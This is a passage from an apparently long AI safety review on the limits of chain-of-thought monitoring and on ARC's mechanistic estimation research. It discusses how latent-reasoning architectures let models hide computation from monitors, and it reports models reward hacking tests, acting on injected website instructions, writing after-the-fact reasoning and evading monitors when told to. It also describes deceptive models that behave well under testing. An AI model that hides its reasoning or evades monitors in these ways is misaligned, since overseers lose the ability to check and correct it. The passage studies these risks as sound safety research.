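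Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) connect this limit to the theory of computation in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve some problems, including some forms of planning, in a reasonable number of steps, but no reasonably sized circuit can solve them in very few *successive* steps. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass.

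### What the argument does not guarantee

The number of layers determines how often the model must write tokens, but not whether a reader can understand them. In the example, the 12 tokens have to carry information from one pass to the next, but their ordinary meaning doesn't have to match that information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each token can carry up to 17 bits, so 12 can carry up to 204.

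We can expect the chain of thought to be readable because models learn to predict human writing before they learn to reason at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an *externalized reasoning property* with two parts. On sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. The first part depends on architecture and the second on training, so either could fail while the other held. Developers could change the architecture, or keep it and train the model until its text no longer reads like English.

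Even if both hold, some reasoning stays out of the text, because later passes can use activations from earlier ones as long as the information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning on a hard task could look harmless while the incriminating part is missing. A model may also write thousands of tokens, far more than the minimum of 12, so the depth limit can't be the only reason chains of thought are as informative as they are.

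### A fragile opportunity

The paper by Korbak and colleagues appeared in July 2025, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It distinguishes two reasons a model may write out its reasoning. One is *necessity*, meaning the model can't finish the task otherwise, and the other is *propensity*, meaning it tends to do so even when it doesn't need to.

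A model may write out its reasoning because the task requires it or because it tends to do so. Either can help a monitor, usually another AI system, that reads the text and flags anything suspicious. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and have explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Nobody knows how much of this reasoning the models needed to write out to complete their tasks. This matters because a tendency to write out reasoning can change without any loss of performance.

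The paper argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought could reliably catch very bad behaviour if the model needs to write out long reasoning to carry it out. The authors think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, especially those involving planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI with important tasks. When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

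"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the chance to monitor models by reading their reasoning as fragile because several ordinary development decisions could end it. Scaling up reinforcement learning on results weakens the pressure to keep a model's reasoning legible. Developers might reward shorter or more presentable reasoning. Training only the final answers can also affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. New architectures might let models do long serial reasoning in their activations instead of in text.

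The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It does not ask them to preserve the chain of thought at any cost. Supervising the reasoning itself might make a model safer in some cases, and an unconditional ban could exclude a better method.

### Telling needed reasoning from explanation after the fact

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the argument from necessity. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the experiment used tasks that models do well only with a chain of thought, and checked whether models could do them well without a monitor noticing what they were doing. The models struggled to do this. The result supports the claim that reasoning tends to be readable when a model needs it for a task, but only for the models of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect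 that enough training could eventually change the result.

Other experiments test whether the text is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite several, including one that Anthropic published in 2025, as evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record. They also point out that these tests usually involve simple questions and don't distinguish between a model needing to write out its reasoning and merely tending to. If a model can answer a question without writing anything, its explanation may be a justification produced after it reached the answer. An unfaithful explanation is then weak evidence of what the model would write on a task that requires written reasoning.

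OpenAI developed three kinds of test that measure monitorability more directly:

- In an *intervention* test, researchers change something in the prompt for some runs. The monitor reads the chain of thought and has to say whether the change was present.
- In a *process* test, the model has answered a hard question correctly, and the monitor has to work out which reasoning steps it used.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor has to predict some property of the model's response, such as whether it breaks a rule.

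With these methods, OpenAI found before Astra's release that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. A small model that thinks for a long time can perform as well as a larger one that thinks briefly, and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a *monitorability tax*. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped.

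*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easier ways to measure two components of monitorability: *legibility*, whether a reader can follow the text, and *coverage*, whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer. A legible chain of thought can still leave out the decisive step. Both measures rely on another language model to judge the text, so neither can establish that the original model used the reasoning it wrote.

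### How latent reasoning removes the limit

In latent reasoning, a network feeds its activations back into itself instead of turning them into text. The 80-layer model could do its 1,000 steps without writing anything by running 13 times, with each run starting from the activations the previous run produced.

Several architectures let a model reason in its activations, outside the readable text. Meta's COCONUT, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final activations back in place of the next token. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. The *full-bandwidth transformer*, proposed in August 2026, passes activations forward alongside ordinary tokens. A full-bandwidth transformer can write a normal-looking chain of thought while also computing in activations that readers can't see, so a readable chain of thought does not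 show that the model relied on that text to reach its answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how much serial computation different designs can perform between points that people can read. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of activations per token, *T* the number of tokens in the whole text, and *K* the number of latent reasoning steps. The expressions omit constant factors. The row for looped transformers applies the same reasoning to a model that repeats all its layers *n* times.

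| Design | What passes on without becoming text | Longest hidden chain of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Activations, upwards only | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | A state that moves on to the next token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Looped transformer | Activations that return to an earlier layer *n* times per token | *nL*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Latent chain of thought | Final activations, which replace the next token | *KL*(log *T* + log *D*) |
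| Memory that stores activations | Activations from earlier uses of the model | No limit set by *L*, *T* and *D* |

A looped transformer is the mildest of these departures. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, and the model carries no more unreadable state from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. But developers can increase the number of loops much more easily than they can add layers to a finished model.

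### Measuring what a design could hide

The expressions in the table come from a more exact quantity that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *opaque serial depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. Adding eight numbers then has a depth of three, because the circuit needs three rounds of addition. The same function *f* can have many circuits, so they define

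depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (longest path in *C*).

The circuits must also be of reasonable size, because otherwise a giant table of stored answers could make almost any system look shallow. A language model's opaque depth is its depth under this definition, measured only over the stretches of computation between readable points, such as generated tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any working circuit gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text, or 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length adds only 20. The smallest model in the family has a limit of 4,490. A low limit restricts how much serial reasoning a model can do outside its chain of thought, while a high limit shows only that the design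 allows such reasoning.

How far readable chain of thought can be relied on depends heavily on which points count as readable. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the limit for DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model, is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if its intermediate text is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read that text.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that settles this before training. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under their rule, a point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and if nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning or changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d*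 activations per token and a text of *S* tokens, the resulting depth is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 80 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Looping all the layers twice would give 13,760, which is still below 17,000, the highest figure Sheffield and colleagues found for any open model with a chain of thought. Looping them 13 times would give 89,440, and 10,000 steps of latent reasoning would give nearly 69 million. Notes and messages to other agents add to the total only if they consist of activations rather than ordinary text.

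The rule doesn't account for most of what happens after pretraining. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the measured depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can calculate in advance, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability. They also report that the measure overstates the concern about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose depth is high only because of some long but very small calculations.

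*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a more basic objection from Geoffrey Irving. He had asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and so far they agreed that a limit on depth is worth little unless it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound", which the post interprets as hundreds of layers. If so, the objection also applies to ordinary transformers, since large ones already have around a hundred. The proven results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish which particular plans fit within 80 or 100 layers. Depth is therefore better for comparing designs than for certifying one as safe, and researchers have to find out by experiment what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

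### How far developers have adopted it

The measured depth of open models has grown little in recent years. Their developers have increased serial computation mostly by having models write more, which keeps that computation in text.

The main reported exception among leading models is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) describes reporting by The Information that part of Astra's architecture is looped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stays legible. He also said that the computational depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

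That is reassuring about Astra as released, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops is adjustable and currently set low. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique, which could lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

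The strength of the temptation depends on how much looping helps. Kahn reports that studies have shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but doesn't name the studies. A reader of the post about Astra understood the main benefit of one recent looped model to be about 30% faster computation from better use of memory. The post describes a research model called Huginn that could run up to 64 loops. It also reproduces an AI-written summary of later papers, in which larger looped models use only two to four. If that summary is right, only a few loops may currently be useful, and future models would be about as deep as today's. Nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading model.

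For the same economic reasons, developers might keep reasoning readable if text remains the most efficient way to add serial computation. It has been efficient so far partly because developers can train a standard transformer on all the tokens of a text in parallel. Designs that reason in latent activations usually lose some of this parallelism, since each step needs the activations from the previous one. An efficient training method for such designs could remove one of the main commercial reasons for keeping reasoning in text.

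### What OpenAI found in Astra

Factors other than architecture can also weaken monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra was better aligned and broke security and safety restrictions less often. Both findings can be true, but lower monitorability makes the reported improvements harder to check.

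OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors given only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both. It scores them with g-mean², which is the share of positive cases a monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 90% of positive cases and leaves 80% of negative cases unflagged scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

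When nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, most of the decline came from it writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit what the monitor needed. OpenAI therefore compared chains of similar length. The gap largely closed in three sets of tests when both models wrote at length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, a set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. One would expect this if the explanation were written after the fact.

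Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although OpenAI traced some of the improvement to flaws in the tests. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra. Astra sometimes evaded detection in tests where OpenAI told it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could conceal reasoning that a task required. This evidence supports the argument from necessity more than it supports relying on the model's habit of explaining itself.

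How far that argument applies depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and this changed a lot between Sol and Astra. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without chain of thought. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take about 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the figure is even roughly right, Astra could do many tasks without written reasoning that Sol could not, though harmful plans may differ a great deal from competition problems.

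The institute also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. That reassurance depended on a limitation of the models of the time, and it stopped holding within the year, although no one had abandoned the transformer. The institute could still understand most of Astra's reasoning, but the text was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases.

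Outside evaluators may see even less. During the institute's tests, the user interface sometimes failed to return summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. An auditor who receives only summaries can lose the benefit of a readable chain of thought even if the developer keeps it.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Before the release, Pachocki said that monitorability was declining for reasons independent of architectural changes. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's decline is unclear. They think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that this may have contributed significantly.

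Even a factor of two in depth could matter. One study suggested that adding 30% more layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six, while the institute's figures for Astra and Sol differ by a factor of 8.6. But one of the study's researchers, who wrote the post on Astra's architecture, has little confidence in the 30% figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Better pretraining would also improve what a model can do in one pass. Extra depth could therefore explain much of the difference, but this rough calculation doesn't establish that it does.

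*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three other causes. Models are becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning. And models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool use, many of which developers have to supervise.

The last of these bears on a rule that OpenAI has tried to follow since its first reasoning models, which is to reward results without supervising the reasoning behind them. Training pressure on the chain of thought can make it less informative. If automated graders never see this text, training does not directly reward the model for making it look good. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview mainly to protect it from such pressure in the long term. When reasoning and communication mix, it is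 harder to separate the text that should be supervised from the text that should not.

OpenAI has also accidentally broken the rule against grading chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. That is encouraging about those runs, but the accident also means that outsiders without access to the training records can't assume a developer has followed its own rule.

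*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that safety arguments of this kind depend on leading AI systems continuing to resemble language models with monitorable reasoning. Developers can partly maintain this by limiting the number of loops, keeping graders away from the reasoning text and paying for longer reasoning. It is much harder to stop more capable models from needing fewer words, because that results from the same pretraining improvements developers are pursuing. Pachocki hopes to compensate by combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read activations, which would make the supervision of future models depend partly on probes and other white-box tools that are still unreliable.

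## A general method that uses each network's own structure

Probes and chain-of-thought monitors rely on regularities that many models share, so researchers have to check whether these still hold whenever developers change how they build AI. A general method could avoid this by taking each network's structure as an input. Proof-checking software already works this way, since one program can check proofs in any branch of mathematics even though each proof uses facts particular to its subject.

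Since 2025, ARC has been looking for a comparable procedure for neural networks. It would apply to every architecture, but it would start from an explanation of how the particular network computes its outputs. In its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC also sought methods that work whatever a network has learned. The newer approach is just as broad, but its method can use what the network has learned. If it succeeds, the same method will work on new architectures, though each will need new explanations.

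### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that set it off, and train the model to behave better on them. The two main weaknesses of this plan are that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and that if catastrophes are rare, developers may never see one in a random sample. ARC's recent work is mostly about the second.

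Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one random input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

To see one directly, developers would need about 10¹⁸ runs, which would take some 32 years at a billion runs a second. But if they know that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each one from about a million runs and multiply the results, for a total of about 3 million. (This gives only a rough figure. With a hundred times as many runs, the typical error in the product would be about 17%.)

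The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If the model met all three whenever it recognised a real chance to escape human control, the probability of a catastrophe could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Measuring each condition separately would give the same three numbers whether or not the conditions were independent, so the developers need evidence of independence from how the model works.

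Real networks will have far more complicated structure than this. ARC expects an explanation to be up to about as long as the network, and perhaps as unreadable to people. It would be in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial explanation that a person can follow.

### Estimating what sampling cannot see

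ARC calls the underlying task *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability of an event that is too rare to measure by sampling, given a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise test for the event. These probabilities matter because they can become much larger when the input distribution changes.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester with black-box access would have to write documents that convince the model of this, and a capable model might notice a wrong detail, such as the name of the president. With a good estimator, the tester could fill in the uncertain details at random. Almost all these documents would be unconvincing, but the estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail and determine that the model would behave badly if all three were active.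 Developers could then train against that possibility without finding a document that triggers it.

ARC's early experiments fell well short of this. They used transformers with one to four layers and defined a "catastrophe" as the model preferring an arbitrary word, such as "tree". The researchers chose words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method about as much computing power as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best white-box method split the model's final activations into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which gave *n*² artificial examples from *n* real ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than *importance sampling*, which favors inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for that bias.

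Hilton describes importance sampling as black-box, but ARC's versions used gradients to choose the inputs, so they required more than query access to the model. The comparison is better read as evidence that searching for suitable inputs beat a crude use of the final activations. It provides little evidence about methods that follow the computation through every layer, which ARC had not yet developed.

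### The matching sampling principle

ARC now works from a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Let *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where *c* sets the question and *x* is a random input. The goal is to estimate the average output over *x*. In outline, the conjecture has this form:

**For every architecture *M***, there is an estimator *G* such that,

**for every choice of parameters θ**, there is an explanation π, at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that,

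**for every tolerance ε > 0**, *G* meets three conditions:

1. It runs in time O(Time(*M*_θ)/ε²), where O leaves out a constant factor.
2. Its error satisfies E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))], where E is an average and Var is a variance.
3. It is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error come from ordinary sampling with 1/ε² runs of the network. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error can be at most √(0.0001 × 0.25), or 0.005.

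The order of the conjecture's quantifiers means that each network can have its own explanation, but a single estimator must work for the whole architecture. ARC points out that a sufficiently general architecture could run any program for a limited time. If the conjecture holds for that architecture, one estimator is enough for all those programs.

The question *c* varies so that an explanation can't simply contain the answer, as it could if the estimator had to answer only one question. With 100 random bits in *c*, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for an explanation to include all the answers.

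ARC asks the estimator only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no further explanation. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those bits are effectively random. An explanation can identify the ten relevant bits, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. That seems plausible, but the principle does not guarantee it.

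The basic principle is also only a claim that an explanation exists, and developers would still have to find it. ARC therefore proposes a stronger version, "train and explain", in which every training algorithm *T* has an explaining algorithm *E*. *E* uses the same random choices as *T*, runs alongside it, and takes at most a constant multiple of *T*'s running time. If *E* took as long as *T*, the total computation would double.

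ARC plans to record a network's structure as training adds it, according to an overview of its research by Mike Winer, who works there. This could avoid an obstacle that ARC found in its work on backdoors, where a finished network can hide its structure even from someone who has all the weights. The method would then require the training process as well as the weights, so a developer who starts from an old model that nobody monitored during training could not use it in this form.

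### What counts as mechanistic

A *mechanistic estimate* is a prediction that an algorithm deduces from how a network works. Sampling instead relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones.

Suppose a simple argument predicts that a network's average output over 40-bit inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰, because it has no structural reason to change its prediction for the trillion or so inputs that weren't tested.

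If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1. Not extrapolating from tested inputs is useful for alignment because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that people try. The same restriction applies inside the network, so a mechanistic estimator cannot assume that two neurons usually fire together because they did so on 100 samples. It may examine randomly chosen cases, as long as it does not treat them as representative.

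ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", yet most of the principle's content depends on that word. Ordinary sampling already meets the time limit and, on average over its random draws, the error limit, so the principle would be almost trivial without the third condition, that the algorithm be mechanistic. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work, and anyone can check a particular algorithm's speed and accuracy. But nobody can prove or refute the whole principle until someone defines the term precisely.

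### The result for wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC published its strongest result so far, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) with random, untrained weights. MLPs are simple networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Given one network's weights, the paper's algorithm estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them.

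A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights, so in a wide network the total is again close to normal. The algorithm calculates each total's mean and variance and how the totals vary together, then uses these to do the same for the following layer. It can also track higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution is from normal. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

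For a network of width *n* (the number of neurons per layer) and a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues compare the time needed for a mean squared error of order ε²:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Sampling | O(*n*²/ε²) |
| Their fastest algorithm | O(*n*/ε²) |

The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers only high-precision estimates, where ε² is at most of order 1/*n*², for networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU. The researchers believe they could extend it to other functions.

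ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* uses ReLU in its main tests. On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, its best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The paper reports that, in some cases, they reached the same accuracy as sampling with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling with *N* runs reveals almost nothing about probabilities well below 1/*N*. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* with an error of less than 30%. If *N* is a million, that is a probability of one in 100 million. However, the events in these tests were unusually large or small outputs from random networks, which are very different from a plan to deceive.

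### Depth, hardware and randomness

The algorithm scales worse with depth than sampling does. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if it tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *L* hidden layers of width *n*, the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*. At a width of 256, raising *K* by one would multiply the running time by about 256. If the constant factor stayed the same, this change would divide the error bound by 64 with 4 hidden layers but by only 8 with 32.

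Using fewer operations also doesn't always make an algorithm faster. ARC made no serious attempt to optimize its algorithms for real hardware, and they often took longer to run than sampling. This is probably the easiest limit to overcome, since better engineering could help without new theory.

ARC has also organised a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its algorithms for random networks. One contestant published a long record of failed ideas, which an AI system mostly wrote. On networks 32 layers deep, the best purely analytic estimates in that record had about 17 times the squared error of the contestant's entry, which combined some analysis with sampling. This is a single unverified report, but it fits the concern about depth.

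The restriction to random weights is much more serious. A random network has learnednothing, so it contains no plans, knowledge or other structure from training. The estimator therefore needs no explanation, and π is empty. Wu and colleagues have shown that deduction can beat sampling on a large class of networks, which was far from obvious. But they have not tested finding and using structure, the part of the plan that is supposed to make the method useful for alignment.

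ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so if researchers could update an explanation after each training step, they would end up with an explanation of the trained network. They do not yet know how to make these updates.

### What training adds

In a random network, a short list of low-order cumulants describes the activations well, but training can make a few specific higher-order cumulants important. Suppose two activations are each independently +1 or −1 at random, and a third is always their product. Each of the three averages 0, and no two are correlated. An algorithm that tracks only averages and pairwise correlations would predict that the product of all three averages 0, but that product is always 1.

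The algorithm could track every group of three neurons, but the number of groups rises quickly with group size. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and about 370 billion groups of six, so an explanation would have to identify the few that matter.

In 2025, ARC's researchers started with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, leaving the first set of weights random and training only the second. They worked out what an explanation could contain and believed an algorithm could learn it during training. But turning the explanation into an estimate required summing an infinite series, and they had no efficient way to do that unless the hidden layer was truly enormous.

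A newer idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, to which methods for random networks might then apply. ARC already doubts that this works exactly as stated. In his overview, Winer writes that his colleagues do not fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves identifying and using structure. He adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

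### The AlgZoo models

ARC has released a collection of trained networks that show how hard it can be to explain even a tiny network. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. Models in the family ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest model that the post analyses has 10 parameters and compares two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the model's decision depends on the sign of

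*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that the weights determine. A correct model should switch its answer exactly when *x*₀ equals *x*₁. In four regions, the relative sizes of *a*₀ and *a*₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the numbers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model is wrong in a thin slice next to the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. From the width of that slice, the researchers estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They needed only a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

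This approach quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC roughly matched sampling and thinks it more or less understands the model. It has not managed this for a model with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

The researchers learned a good deal about the larger model. Five of its 16 hidden neurons calculate quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest excluding a particular recent one. By extending this pattern, the researchers built their own network that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of the trained model's accuracy. They could build a network that performs the task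 well without fully understanding how the trained one performs it.

ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models. Sampling is hard to beat here because 10,000 runs of such a small network take almost no compute and would usually measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's methods are more useful for rare events. Researchers also did the analysis mostly by hand, whereas ARC wants an algorithm to find explanations. Even so, several researchers could not fully explain one of these small networks, and a trillion-parameter model is more than two billion times as large.

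### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. ARC lists his posts about the plan's obstacles alongside its own posts. He doubts ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

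Matolcsi was more worried about facts that a model learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to assume some such facts. But an explanation that also assumed the model behaves well when people ask it to could not help detect deception.

The procedure would also have limited computing power, so it would have to decide what to explain first, a problem Matolcsi calls *capacity allocation*. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A procedure that looks for the deepest explanations could use all its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach a hidden plan to deceive. Rewarding it only for explaining the model's performance might not help, because the plan may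 have no effect on performance. Matolcsi considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search, but knew of no way to trace its signals back through the model.

Since returning to ARC, Christiano has answered both concerns. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the procedure should look for a simpler fact that implies it. Christiano also thinks that explanations no longer require capacity allocation. A single explanation, roughly as long as the network, should cover the structure the network learned, and the estimator can spend extra time on unstructured details. Researchers would still have to decide which facts about the data to model.

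This makes the goal much clearer but no easier to reach. Christiano accepts that the plan now looks more ambitious and that more of the difficulty comes in its early steps. His answer also makes AlgZoo a more important test. AlgZoo's models can take random numbers from a known distribution as input, so unexplained facts about the world can't account for a failure. If ARC is right, an algorithm should be able to find an explanation of their behaviour with a reasonable amount of computation.

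Winer defends learning about the data by sampling, arguing that training has optimized the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized nature in this way. This distinction is sensible for many kinds of data, but it is less reassuring when hostile users or other AI systems supply the inputs.

### Trained networks since August 2026

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding those explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. The result for random networks doesn't bear very directly on either claim, because those networks have little structure to explain.

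ARC's list of posts includes no new result on trained networks since Christiano's return in August 2026. Two months is too short for this to count heavily against the approach. But ARC has set the specific challenge of matching sampling on the 432-parameter model. Performance is averaged over slightly altered versions of the model's weights so that one lucky guess does not count. Matolcsi has said he would be extremely impressed by a method that could explain several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6–12 months.

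## Stating results with their structural assumptions

Nobody can yet apply ARC's method to a trained model of practical size, so for now the safety results that developers can use depend on features that today's models happen to share. A possible compromise is to let researchers use any structure, as long as they publish a *conditional result*, a safety claim stated with the structural assumptions it depends on. This fits Christiano's approach in *My research methodology*, where he wrote that when a failure story contradicts something researchers want to rely on, they should name that assumption and explain why it excuses the failure.

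A conditional result is most useful when it has four parts. For a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, they could look like this:

- The *assumption* is that a model planning a harmful action writes down enough of the plan for a reader to recognise it.
- The *evidence* is a set of experiments in which models could not carry out comparable plans without writing the incriminating steps.
- The *guarantee* is that the monitor misses at most 2% of harmful actions while the assumption holds.
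- The *sign of failure* is an observation that would show the assumption no longer holds, such as a model that completes comparable plans when researchers prevent it from writing any reasoning.

Many papers list limitations, so readers learn that a result might not hold elsewhere. If a paper also gives a sign of failure, readers can tell when the result has stopped holding.

### How the assumption limits the guarantee

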